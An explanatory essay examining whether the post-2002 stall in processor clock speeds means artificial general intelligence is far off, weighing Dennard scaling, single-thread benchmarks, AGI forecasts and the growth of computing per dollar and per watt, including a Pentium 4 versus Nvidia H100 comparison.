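# Does the stall in processor clock speeds since 2002 show that artificial general intelligence is far off?

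## Clock speed, and why it stopped rising

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs each second. Intel's 8088 chip ran at 5 million cycles a second in 1979, and Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3 billion in November 2002. More than twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips run at about 6 billion. Some people infer from this stall that artificial general intelligence is far off, since the machines that would run it have nearly stopped getting faster. Others reply that a better measure is the amount of computing per dollar or per watt, which kept rising.

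Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at about human level or better. Definitions vary, mostly in whether AGI must match a typical person or an expert in every field.

### Cycles, cores and threads

A processor carries out a program as a long list of simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A clock signal keeps its circuits in step, and one tick of that clock is a cycle. A megahertz (MHz) is a million cycles a second and a gigahertz (GHz) a billion. The time a program takes is

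run time = instructions × cycles per instruction × time per cycle

A program of 6 billion instructions takes two seconds on a 3 GHz chip that completes one instruction per cycle. Doubling the clock speed to 6 GHz cuts that to one second, and so does a design that completes two instructions per cycle at 3 GHz. *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a National Research Council report on the slowdown by a committee of computer scientists and engineers, noted that the popular press and chip marketing had often used clock frequency as a proxy for performance, and called this misleading for that reason.

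A core is the part of a chip that runs instructions. Desktop processors had one until the mid-2000s and now have many. A thread is a single sequence of instructions, and a program with only one thread can use only one core at a time. Speed can mean latency, the time one task takes from start to finish, or throughput, the total work finished per second. Extra cores can raise throughput without reducing latency, just as a second supermarket till can double the number of customers served per hour without shortening the time it takes to scan each customer's groceries.

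The graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip designed almost entirely for throughput. It applies the same simple calculation to many numbers at once. Engineers first made GPUs to draw images, but GPUs are now the main hardware for AI. The usual unit for their work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. Their speed is given in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures throughput but not how long any single step takes.

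### Why smaller transistors used to mean faster clocks

A processor consists of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and most of its heat used to come from flipping them. *CPU DB*, a 2012 article on a Stanford database of 790 processors, breaks this switching power down into factors that engineers usually write as

P = αCV²f

Here f is the clock frequency and V is the supply voltage. C is the capacitance, which is the charge a circuit must move for each volt, and α is the share of circuits that switch in an average cycle. Voltage matters most because it is squared.

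In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor in every dimension by a factor k and lower its voltage by the same factor. The National Research Council puts k at about 1.4 for a typical generation of chips. Shorter wires bring the capacitance down to C/k. The voltage falls to V/k. The transistor also switches in 1/k of the time, so the clock can rise to kf. Put together, the power of one circuit becomes

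(C/k) × (V/k)² × (kf) = CV²f / k²

which is about half of what it was. But the circuit also takes up half the area, so twice as many fit in the same space, and the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. This is Dennard scaling. Each generation brought twice the transistors and a clock 40% faster, for no extra heat.

All of that depends on the voltage going down, and in the early 2000s the voltage nearly stopped falling. A transistor that is off holds back current with an energy barrier, whose height is called the threshold voltage. Electrons in warm silicon have a spread of energies, so a few always get over the barrier. This leakage current grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts engineers take off the threshold, according to the National Research Council. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, where leakage was too small to matter. Lowering one to 300 millivolts would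 multiply the leakage by 100,000. Shrinking the transistor doesn't help, because the spread of energies depends on temperature, not size.

By the 90-nanometre generation, which reached Intel's desktop chips in 2004, leakage made up a noticeable part of a chip's power use. Engineers nearly stopped lowering the threshold voltage. They also had to lower the supply voltage more slowly, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the supply and threshold voltages.

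With V stuck, the same sum gives a very different answer:

(C/k) × V² × (kf) = CV²f

Each circuit now uses as much power as its larger predecessor, and twice as many fit in the same space, so heat per square millimetre doubles every generation if clock speed keeps rising. If clock speed stays the same, heat per square millimetre still rises by 40%. The National Research Council gives 130 watts as the physical limit for cooling a processor with air, and the fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 was already a 115-watt chip, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *a decade at the ceiling*. Air cooling therefore could not handle even one doubling on a chip of the same size.

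The standard explanation, the failure of Dennard scaling, is correct but incomplete. Designers had also been raising clock speeds much faster than smaller transistors alone allowed. They did this by splitting the handling of each instruction into more and shorter stages, so that less had to be done in each cycle. Intel's 386 of 1985 had two stages, and the last Pentium 4 design had more than thirty. *CPU DB* estimates that the processors of 2012 would have run at around 500 MHz if clock speeds had risen only as fast as transistors improved.

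This used a lot of power. After factoring out better manufacturing, the National Research Council found that the Pentium 4 was about 6 times faster than Intel's 486 but used 23 times the power. Heat per unit area had been rising for years before voltage stopped falling, and it increased by a factor of more than 32 between the 386 and 2005. Part of the steep rise in clock speed in the 1990s therefore came from a technique with limited room for further gains, which makes the stop look more sudden on a graph.

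### The record

Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, counted a more than 750-fold rise in Intel's PC clock speeds over the 25 years from the 8088, or about 30% a year. The later part of the climb was steeper. TU Wien's *CPU clock speed*, a page by Anton Ertl, lists the fastest chip of each design in each manufacturing generation. It shows that clock speeds roughly doubled per generation down to 180 nanometres, with a new generation every two years. The Pentium 4's clock speed rose by a factor of 1.73 at the next step, to 130 nanometres, and by a factor of 1.10 at the step to 90, but did not rise at the step to 65.

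The Pentium 4's release dates show the same slowdown. The chip came out at 1.5 GHz in November 2000. Two years later Intel (2002) announced a 3.06 GHz version, the first commercial microprocessor to run at 3 billion cycles a second. By February 2004 the fastest model on Intel's price list ran at 3.4 GHz, and the line ended at 3.8 GHz. Clock speed thus rose 104% in the first two years and 24% in roughly the next two.

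Intel had planned to raise clock speeds further. In May 2004 it cancelled Tejas, the planned next Pentium 4, and a related server chip, Jayhawk, to concentrate on chips with two cores, as Semiconductor Digest's *Intel drops products, refocuses on "dual core"* (2004) reported. In October it cancelled a 4 GHz version of the existing Pentium 4, according to The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004).

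R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* attributes the May decision to power consumption and the difficulty of making high-frequency chips at 90 nanometres, but an Intel spokesman told IT World Canada that engineering difficulties had nothing to do with it. His denial is hard to believe, because within two weeks the New York Times reported that Intel had acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall", according to The Kurzweil Library's summary of the story, *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004).

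Chips could still go faster when clock speeds stalled. Hobbyists were already running Pentium 4s at 6 GHz, and the analyst Dean McCarron, in CDRinfo's *Intel kills plans for 4GHz Pentium*, thought Intel could probably have produced a 4 GHz chip. But testing it enough to guarantee that speed in all conditions would have cost far more than the sales were worth. Higher clock speeds have mostly not been worth pursuing since.

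The next doubling took twenty years. Intel (2023) announced the first PC processor to reach 6.0 GHz as sold, and Intel (2024) followed with one at 6.2 GHz. No manufacturer seems to have gone higher since. TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz* noted in December 2026 that the desktop chips of AMD, Intel's main rival, had topped out at 5.7 GHz since 2022. It also reported a rumour that AMD's next desktop chips will pass 6 GHz, which another leaker disputes. Intel's next flagship is rumoured to peak at 5.5 GHz, below its 2024 chip.

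The rise from 3.06 to 6.2 GHz averages about 3.4% a year, and even that overstates the growth, because the recent figures are brief peaks that a chip often reaches only while most of its cores are idle. If clock speeds had kept doubling every two years from late 2002, a desktop computer would now run at over 12,000 GHz. Nobody expected speeds that high, but Semiconductor Engineering reports past predictions of around 30 GHz for 2010.

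### Which year did it stop?

Sources date the break anywhere from 2000 to 2005, mostly because they measure different things. The clock speed of the fastest desktop chips last fit the old trend in late 2002. Intel's product plans place the break in 2004. Benchmark scores do too, since the National Research Council found that they improved by more than 50% a year until about then and more slowly afterwards. For power, the break came in about 2005, when *CPU DB* says the industry hit its "power wall" and moved to several cores per chip.

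The same article also dates the stagnation of clock frequencies to 2000. That is hard to reconcile with the Pentium 4, whose clock speed doubled after that year.

Performance growth seems to have already slowed before 2004. AnandTech's *The brakes on CPU power* cited a Swedish study that measured growth of 58% a year from 1985 to 1996 but only 41% from 1996 to 2004. 2002 is still a fair date for the stall in clock speed, but 2004 is better for claims about how fast programs ran.

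### Single-thread performance and transistor counts

Until 2002, clock speed was a good guide to how fast a processor ran programs. The standard measure of program speed is SPEC, a suite of test programs that manufacturers run on their own machines. Intel's reported score on the integer tests roughly doubled along with clock speed, from 535 for the 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 of 2000 to 1,099 for the 3.06 GHz model of 2002.

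Single-threaded performance kept rising after clock speeds stalled, but more slowly. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (Preshing, 2012) collected 5,052 SPEC results for 715 processor models over 17 years. Many of the results came from compilers that automatically spread the work over several cores, so Preshing excluded the six test programs that seemed to benefit most from this. On the floating-point tests, which use numbers with fractional parts, performance grew by 64% a year before 2004 and by 21% a year afterward. On the integer tests, mainstream processors improved 28-fold between 1996 and 2004, then 4.6-fold, or 21% a year, over the next eight years.

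Preshing drew the mainstream integer line by eye, and others gave lower estimates. Bill Dally of the GPU maker Nvidia put the recent rate nearer 5%. But individual chips in the data support the larger figure. A Pentium 4 at 3.2 GHz scored 8.1 in February 2004, and a cheap Pentium at 2.9 GHz scored 31.7 in June 2011, almost four times the speed on a slower clock. The gain came from the other terms of the run-time equation, mainly more work done in each cycle, with some help from larger on-chip memory and better compilers.

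How fast single threads have improved since then is less certain. A reader updated Preshing's graphs in February 2014, and no yearly series by the same method seems to have followed. In 2014 Intel sold a desktop chip that peaked at 4.4 GHz, and in 2024 it sold one that peaked at 6.2 GHz, a rise of about 3.5% a year. Any further gain in speed between the two had to come from something other than clock speed. The Shape of Code's *cpu frequency not relevant to spec benchmark performance* (2025) argued that clock frequency no longer explains SPEC scores at all. It also found no connection between a system's clock frequency and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can reach the processor.

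Transistor counts are a third trend, and the only one of the three that Moore's law describes. The law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and it implies nothing about how fast they switch. The first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. The 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 had about 125 million, and a comparable Intel desktop chip of 2014 had 1.4 billion, an elevenfold rise over ten years, for a peak clock only 16% higher. (Elevenfold is somewhat short of Moore's pace, which would have given a factor of 32.)

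Mujtaba (2026) reported in *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core* that AMD's server processors of July 2026 have up to 203 billion transistors. Such a processor is much bigger and more expensive than any in a desktop, but it runs at just over 5 GHz, slower than a forecaster in 2002 would have expected. The transistors have gone into as many as 256 cores, and a single-threaded program can use only one of them.

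## The case that stalled clocks put AGI far off

The argument from clock speed to a distant AGI runs roughly like this:

1. AI advanced because computers got faster.
2. The speed that every program gained for free came from rising clock speeds.
3. Clock speeds nearly stopped rising after about 2002.
4. AGI needs much faster computers than today's.
5. So AGI is far off.

To reach this conclusion, the argument must also assume that nothing else can replace the lost growth in clock speed. Its supporters rarely state this assumption, though most of the disagreement is about it.

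### Faster computers and better AI

Eric Holloway, an electrical and computer engineer, makes a good case in Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* (2019) that AI advanced because computers improved. He points out that the main techniques are old. Backpropagation, which adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors, came out of control theory in the 1960s, and researchers applied it to neural networks in the 1970s. The convolutional network, a design mostly for images, dates from the 1980s. Because these methods only took off decades later, Holloway attributes their success to more processing power and more data.

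This goes a bit too far, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates only from 2017. A bigger problem for the clock-speed argument is that Holloway credits GPUs, which offer throughput, not fast clocks. He writes that AI performance "really jumped" when GPUs went mainstream, which happened after clock speeds had stalled. So his history supports the claim that AI advanced because of more computing, but not because of faster clocks.

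The premise also draws support from the forecasts of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the idea of a singularity, in which AI improves itself in a runaway loop. He estimates when machines will match people by extrapolating the exponential growth of computing. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* complained that he answered objections by appealing to Moore's law and the acceleration of technology. Anyone who uses the growth of computing to date AGI has to predict a later date if that growth slows.

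Many people also took that curve to describe speed. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, one of the most popular versions of Moore's law is that transistors' switching speed doubles, which lets a computer run twice as fast. Hackaday's *Exponential Growth in Linear Time* (2015) describes a "Moore's Law of the clock speed", in which processors went from 1 MHz in 1974 to 12.5 MHz in the early 1980s, and says it broke down in 2004.

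Kurzweil's answer to this argument, as a poster explained it in *Ray Kurzweil's 'Law of Accelerating Returns'*, a thread on the Straight Dope forum, is that computing grows through a series of S-shaped curves, one for each technology. Transistors replaced relays and vacuum tubes, and he expects another technology to replace transistors. On this view, each curve is expected to flatten, and growth continues if a successor arrives in time.

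### The end of the free lunch

*The Free Lunch Is Over*, an essay for programmers by the software engineer Herb Sutter (2004), is the classic account of what programs lost when clock speeds stalled. For decades, new machines had made every program faster, usually without any change to the program. Sutter traced this to three improvements in processors: higher clock speeds, more work in each cycle, and larger caches (fast memory on the chip).

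Extra cores don't do that. Two 3 GHz cores don't match one 6 GHz core, Sutter explained, because coordinating them takes time. Intel was then talking about chips with 100 cores, but most programs at the time were single-threaded and could use at most a hundredth of such a chip's processing power. In 2005, ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, noted that mainstream software had been able to ignore parallel computing for 30 years.

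Rewriting a program to use many cores is hard, and sometimes impossible. "A few rare classes of applications are naturally parallelizable, but most aren't," Sutter wrote. Clock speeds had already fallen far behind the pre-2003 trend, which he noted would have brought Intel's first 10 GHz chips in early 2005.

All of this is strong evidence that ordinary programs lost something valuable. It is weaker evidence about AI. Sutter doesn't mention AI and was writing about software for desktop computers and small servers. He expected throughput to keep growing exponentially for some years for any program that could use many cores. The free lunch therefore ended for AI only if AI is like most programs rather than his rare exceptions.

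Whether a job can be split up depends on the goal. Sutter shows this with an analogy often used to argue that some jobs can't be split. Nine women can't produce a baby in one month, but they can produce nine babies in nine months. Similarly, an AI lab that wants one long chain of reasoning to finish sooner has a different problem from a lab that wants to do an enormous number of similar calculations.

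### How much more speed AGI needs

Nobody knows how much computing AGI needs, so it is hard to show directly that it needs far more than today's machines offer, but a forecast can supply a figure. In 2017 AIwire's *Artificial Super-Intelligence* quoted Richard Windsor, an analyst at Edison Investment Research, who thought that computers would have to improve exponentially for another 23 years before they became more intelligent than humans. At the pace he uses, a doubling every 18 months, they would improve by a factor of about 40,000 in that time.

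Windsor meant computing capability in general. But suppose that AGI needed a single thread to run 40,000 times faster. At the 50% a year by which benchmark scores rose before 2004, this would take about 26 years. At the 21% a year that Preshing measured afterwards, it would take about 56. If the only improvement came from clock speed, which has risen 3.4% a year over the past two decades, it would take more than 300. So even if single-threaded speed is what matters, the date depends heavily on whether we count the extra work that processors now do in each cycle.

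A commenter on johnnyb's *Will the End of Moore's Law Halt AI Progress?*, a Slashdot post about Holloway's article, objected to the premise that hardware limits AI. Faster hardware gives the same answers sooner, the commenter argued, so if hardware were the bottleneck, there would already be very smart AI that thinks very slowly. This would be a good objection if someone had already written the program for AGI and only needed a machine to run it, but it is weaker for AI that learns, because a machine that is too slow never finishes the training.

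Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* gives a formula for the amount of computing that goes into training a model:

compute = training time × number of cores × peak FLOP/s × utilization rate

Utilization is the share of the peak speed that the training run achieves. A lab with only a few months and a limited budget for chips can train a bigger model if the chips are faster, so speed does affect what AI can do. But the formula doesn't include clock speed, and doubling the number of cores has the same effect as doubling the speed of each. Anyone who argues from clock speed has to explain why adding cores can't substitute for making each core faster.

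### Three versions of the claim

The boldest claim people base on the stall is that AGI is impossible without faster clocks. But the human brain has general intelligence even though its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, millions of times slower than a processor's clock ticks, so general intelligence evidently doesn't require fast parts. A defender of the claim could reply that AI on silicon works differently and needs a longer chain of steps than a brain does, but would then have to say which steps those are.

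It is more plausible that progress towards AGI has been slower than the trend before 2002 implied. If a forecaster in 2000 assumed that every program would keep speeding up by 50% a year, and AGI depended on that speedup, the forecast was too early. But someone forecasting today starts from current computers and AI, which already reflect more than twenty years of nearly flat clock speeds. Adding a further delay for the stall would count it twice.

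The narrowest claim is that extra processors can't shorten a chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. Amdahl's law limits how much they can speed up any job that contains such a chain. A *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* makes a related point, that no algorithm can run faster than its slowest component. Thorstad uses it to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an ever-increasing rate.

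Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues for a fast intelligence explosion, also distinguishes the returns on faster serial thinking from those on more parallel thinking, according to *New report*, the announcement of his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. So the distinction is sound whichever side one takes. But it concerns how quickly an AI could do certain things, and an AGI that took a week to produce a proof or a chip design would still be an AGI.

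### Who argues from clock speed

Nobody seems to have published a full defence of the clock-speed argument under their own name. The closest is *Recent rate of computer processing growth*, a blog post by the software engineer William Hertling (2013), who didn't accept the conclusion. He described a discussion of the singularity in which several writers said that growth in processing power was declining. He agreed that a lasting slowdown "dramatically decreases the likelihood of human-grade AI arising".

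As Hertling describes it, the writers' chart showed that instructions completed per unit of clock speed had stalled about ten years earlier. That is nearly the reverse of what happened, since clock speed itself stalled.

Hertling then checked a Wikipedia table of processor speeds in instructions per second. Growth had slowed from 51% a year between 1996 and 2003 to 29% a year over the next decade. Within that decade, it was 53% a year up to 2008 and 9% afterward, though the later figure rose to 31% when he ended the series in 2012 with a faster server chip. He also added up the processing power of the devices he owned, which were a laptop and a phone in 2008 and included a tablet by 2013. The total had grown by 51% a year, and he wrote that he was not giving up on the singularity yet.

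These figures mostly measure throughput. The 53% is far above Preshing's 21% for single programs, presumably because the table counts the work of all of a chip's cores. Adding a tablet also doesn't make any program on a laptop run faster. Hertling answered a worry about speed with figures for total capacity, which is fair only if AI can use capacity spread across cores and devices.

Otherwise the argument appears mostly as a remark in online discussions. In the *Ray Kurzweil's 'Law of Accelerating Returns'* thread, a poster called Sam Stone wrote that the last doubling of processor speed had taken about five years instead of two, and that chipmakers were adding cores because it was getting harder to make each core faster. Stone gave this and the slow progress of software as reasons not to trust extrapolation, and thought nobody could tell whether a singularity was likely in our lifetimes.

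When a reader of johnnyb's Slashdot post wrote that processors had stopped getting faster three years earlier, another answered that only their clock rates had stopped rising. A commenter on LessWrong's *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* went further and said that new processors outperformed the Pentium 4 by as much as Moore's law would predict, some of them at half the clock speed. That overstates the improvement for single programs. In Preshing's data, the performance of Pentiums rose not quite fourfold between 2004 and 2011, while doubling every two years would have raised it more than elevenfold.

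Better-known sceptics argue on other grounds. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, denied that a singularity would arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) summarizes his argument, which is about software and how little anyone understands the brain.

### The nearest published arguments

Windsor, writing in AIwire, expected physics to get in the way of smaller transistors at around 5 nanometres. The most advanced chips of 2017 belonged to the 10-nanometre generation. He thought progress in computing would "slow to a crawl" at that limit until someone developed a new kind of transistor, which would take far too long. (Chipmakers have since gone past 5 nanometres, at least in the names they give their manufacturing generations.) He also thought three problems in AI itself were decades from a solution: learning from much less data, applying what a system has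 learned in one task to another, and having AI build its own models.

His conclusion was about superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI. Fifteen years after clock speeds stalled, he still described the pace of Moore's law as "breakneck", so anyone who cites him as saying that the growth that matters ended in 2002 reverses his view.

Holloway's argument in Mind Matters starts from a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. If a dataset X contains some information about a quantity Y, then no processing of X can increase that information. In symbols,

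I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another and f is any way of processing the data. AI is a form of processing, so Holloway reasons that it can improve only by taking in more data. The limit is then how much data machines can process per second, which he ties to Moore's law. Transistors can't shrink forever, and he quotes a 2016 report that Intel expected only about five more years of shrinking from silicon. At some point, which he calls "peak AI", further improvement would no longer be worth the investment.

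The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that AI needs more data to improve. It limits how much information a dataset contains, and a method may extract only a small part of that. A codebreaker with a better method, for example, can read more of an encrypted message without receiving any more text. Holloway denies that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but he doesn't say when AGI might arrive. The bottleneck he names is throughput, which kept growing after clock speeds stalled.

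Brian Chau's 2023 essay on diminishing returns in machine learning offers the strongest support for the clock-speed argument, although Chau doesn't make that argument either. He calls parallel processing the most important source of AI's gains, and complains that people stress Moore's law when most of the improvement in AI hardware came from organizing chips better for parallel work. He tries to show that these gains will run out too. If he is right, nothing in hardware will be left to make up for the lost growth in clock speed.

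Chau argues that some gains come only once. General-purpose software used to waste much of a GPU's power, and engineers removed most of that waste by writing low-level instructions specifically for machine learning. An expert can still improve those instructions, but by much less than the first engineers did. Chau also points to the cost of training larger models. He cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that training a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, would cost about $300 million and take 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs about three months. A model ten times larger would cost about $30 billion and take more than two years even with a million A100s. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers has since argued separately that progress in GPUs is running out.

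Chau puts the chance of AGI by 2043 below 5%. He bases that number on more than hardware, since the essay is the first of three and he expected algorithms and data to slow down in the same way. The $30 billion figure also assumes that the chip and the training method stay the same. Nvidia had released the A100 in 2020, and Chau accepts that better model designs would make training cheaper. His forecast therefore depends on how much more computing and AI each dollar will buy, and a chip's clock speed is a poor guide to either.

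## The case for measuring work per dollar and per watt

A company that trains an AI model has a budget and a supply of electricity, and it can use as many processors as these allow. Two formulas set the limit on its computing:

operations = dollars × operations per dollar

operations per second = watts × operations per joule

A company can keep adding processors until it runs out of money or power, so the computing it can do depends on operations per dollar and per joule (a watt is a joule per second). A faster clock helps only if it makes each operation cheaper or makes it use less energy, and a slower one does no harm if more processors can make up for it. Operations per dollar and per joule kept rising after 2002, so the computing available for AI kept growing. The usual reply to the argument from clock speed is that the stall therefore gives no reason to think AGI is far off.

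Computing can get cheaper even when clock speeds barely change. In November 2002, Intel charged $637 each for its 3.06 GHz Pentium 4 in orders of a thousand. By late 2005, a 3 GHz Pentium 4 cost $218 (Nordhaus 2007, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*), so the same money bought almost three times as many chips. Part of the drop is the premium that buyers pay for the fastest chip on sale, which the 2002 model was and the 2005 model was not.

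### Where the measure came from

The roboticist Hans Moravec began to think about the price of computing when the speed of his own computers had stopped rising. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reports that by the early 1970s the machines available to AI researchers had run at about 1 million instructions per second (1 MIPS) for 20 years, and that they stayed at that speed for about another 15, while their price kept falling. A transistor cost $100 in 1950, $1 in 1960 and 1 cent in 1970. A 1 MIPS computer cost about a million dollars in the 1970s and tens of thousands by the mid-1980s.

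In 1974 Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about a trillion operations per second. No single machine came near that, but Intel had started selling a whole computer on one chip. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of these chips within about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

As computing prices fell, AI labs bought cheaper machines of the same speed instead of faster ones. Robots only began to manage tasks like long-distance driving in the 1990s, after the computers available to them had reached 100 MIPS. Cheaper computing therefore helps AI only if someone spends the savings on more computing.

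Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, plotted how many MIPS $1,000 would buy from 1900 onward. The amount rose a thousandfold by 1940, with mechanical and electromechanical calculators, and another millionfold by 1980. By the late 1990s it seemed to be doubling every 12 months.

He chose $1,000 for an economic reason. He had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 100 million MIPS, and the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of that. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no point in using one to imitate a single person when people are so much cheaper. He thought machines with human-like abilities would make sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

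Moravec underestimated how much companies would spend on AI, but he saw why such spending could pay off. A developer can train a program once on a big computer and copy it to any number of small ones, so all its users share the cost of training.

Kurzweil uses almost the same unit, calculations per second per $1,000, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. This puts very different machines on one chart, which lets Kurzweil call Moore's law the fifth paradigm of computing growth, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. A speaker who presents the chart in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024) defends the unit by pointing out that "nobody buys transistors". Intel may care how many transistors are on a chip, but its customers want computation and storage,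 and the same reasoning applies to clock cycles.

The dots on that chart are the price-performance leaders of their day, so its smooth curve shows the best value available at the time rather than the typical machine. Nordhaus's history is more careful. He collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from hand calculation to the PCs of 2006, and estimated what a computation cost on each, including capital and operating costs. That cost fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006, and nearly all of the fall came after a break in the trend around 1944.

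Nordhaus also recorded cycle speeds, so his table of medians shows how much of the fall in the cost of computing came from faster clocks. Computations per dollar doubled about 37 times between the 1940s and the years 2000 to 2006. Roughly 16 of those doublings match the rise in cycle speed. About 13 came from more work per cycle, and the other 8 or so from machines that cost less to own and run. Faster clocks were thus the largest single source of cheaper computing over this period, but they accounted for less than half of the doublings.

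*Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) combines performance data, mostly from Nordhaus, with measurements of the power each machine drew at full load. Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every year and a half from 1946 to 2009, although Koomey later found a slower pace after 2000, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*. The 2011 paper attributes the improvement in both cost and energy to smaller transistors, which are cheaper to make and need less power.

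None of these histories can show whether AI needs cheap computing or fast computing, because until 2002 computing became cheaper and faster together. The years since are a better test. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) asked whether slower progress in computing could explain many countries' weak productivity growth since the mid-2000s. When they included new types of chip and cloud computing, they found that the cost of computation had kept falling rapidly. The decline slowed only from the mid-2010s, about a decade after clock speeds stalled.

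### A Pentium 4 and an H100

A chip's peak speed is

operations per second = clock speed × operations per cycle

The Pentium 4 can add four pairs of 32-bit numbers every two cycles and multiply another four pairs in the same two cycles, which makes four operations per cycle. At 3.06 GHz that is about 12 billion FLOP/s.

Nvidia's H100, a GPU for AI that the company announced in 2022, has 16,896 cores for 32-bit arithmetic, according to NVIDIA (2022). Each can do a multiplication and an addition in every cycle. It also has 528 tensor cores, which are circuits that only multiply and add blocks of numbers, the main operation in a neural network. They reach 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, in a table by the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood. (NVIDIA's datasheet gives twice that figure, but only for networks in which half the numbers are zeros in a regular pattern, so that the chip can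 skip them.)

| | Pentium 4, 32-bit | H100, 32-bit | H100, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 3.06 GHz | 1.98 GHz | 1.98 GHz |
| Operations per cycle | 4 | 33,792 | about 500,000 |
| FLOP/s | 12.2 billion | 66.9 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Speed relative to the Pentium 4 | 1 | about 5,500 | about 81,000 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, clock speed fell to 0.65 of its old value while operations per cycle rose about 125,000-fold, so operations per second rose about 81,000-fold. The H100 may run its tensor cores somewhat below its top clock speed. If so, clock speed fell further and operations per cycle rose more, but the gain in operations per second is the same.

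The result of this calculation depends on the version of the H100. The 1.98 GHz clock and 989 trillion FLOP/s belong to the 700-watt model, according to Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*. A 350-watt plug-in card, also sold as the H100, runs at 1.755 GHz and reaches 756 trillion FLOP/s. Combining the card's clock speed with the 700-watt model's FLOP/s gives a 140,000-fold rise in operations per cycle, which is wrong for both versions.

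At equal precision the gain is about 15 times smaller, 5,500 instead of 81,000. The larger figure is closer to what AI developers gained, because neural networks usually tolerate the rounding errors of 16-bit numbers and the Pentium 4 had no fast way to compute with such numbers. But 5,500 better measures how far the hardware improved at the same job.

Both figures compare one chip with another, but the reply is about work per dollar and per watt. The last Pentium 4, at 3.8 GHz and 115 watts, did about 0.13 billion operations per joule. The H100 does about 96 billion per joule in 32-bit arithmetic, about 700 times as many. In 16-bit arithmetic, it does about 11,000 times as many as the Pentium 4.

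Suppose renting an H100 costs $2.65 an hour, or about $23,000 a year. The same sum would have bought 36 of the 3.06 GHz Pentium 4s at Intel's price. One H100 is about 150 times as fast as all 36 together in 32-bit arithmetic, and about 2,200 times as fast in 16-bit. The comparison is rough, because a Pentium 4 would last longer than a year but also needed electricity and a computer around it. Still, the gain per dollar is clearly far below the gain per chip, because an H100 costs much more than a Pentium 4.

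Faster clocks still account for some of the gains in chip performance. NVIDIA says the H100 has about six times the peak speed of its predecessor, the A100. A faster clock contributes a factor of about 1.3, and more processing blocks contribute a factor of 1.2. Each block also does twice the work per cycle, and switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the speed again.

### The fastest computer of 2002

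Japan's Earth Simulator was the fastest computer in the world in 2002. Its 5,120 processors had a combined peak of about 41 trillion 64-bit operations per second. They ran mostly at 500 MHz, a sixth of the clock speed of that year's best desktop PC. So even in the year clock speeds stalled, the most powerful computer was not the one with the fastest clock.

One H100 can do 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second when it multiplies matrices, and about 34 trillion otherwise. The first figure is above the Earth Simulator's peak and the second is slightly below it. The H100 has a faster clock and does fewer operations per cycle, about 34,000 against the Earth Simulator's 82,000, so it is a poor example of progress without faster clocks.

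The gain is in power and price. Estimates for the Earth Simulator vary, but it cost hundreds of millions of dollars and drew at least 3 million watts, more than 4,000 times as much as an H100 draws. Nordhaus gives a firmer price for another supercomputer, IBM's Blue Horizon, which listed at $50 million in 2002 and ran at 1.7 trillion FLOP/s. Matching one H100 would have taken 20 to 39 Blue Horizons, costing $1 billion to $2 billion.

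The price of computing was already falling fast while clock speeds were stalled. In 2004, by Moravec's account, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 ordinary desktop Macintoshes, with two processors each, for about $6 million, and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. The price per operation was about a fiftieth of Blue Horizon's list price two years earlier.

However, the Earth Simulator had far more memory than an H100, about 10 trillion bytes compared with 80 billion. Moravec noted that computers had always had roughly one byte of memory for each instruction per second, because a machine with much less can run only small programs quickly. The H100 has about one byte for every 840 operations per second. Holding the Earth Simulator's largest simulations would take about 125 H100s, which together draw close to 90,000 watts, or about 1/35 of the power the Earth Simulator used.

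### How a slower clock saves energy

By the formula for switching power, P = αCV²f, a core's power depends on its clock speed and on the square of its voltage. A slower clock gives transistors more time to switch, so they can work at a lower voltage. Suppose an engineer halves a core's clock and lowers its voltage to 80%. Its power becomes

0.8² × 0.5 = 0.32

of what it was. Two such cores do as much work per second as the original for 64% of the power. Three do 50% more work for 96% of the power. But a program with a single thread now takes twice as long.

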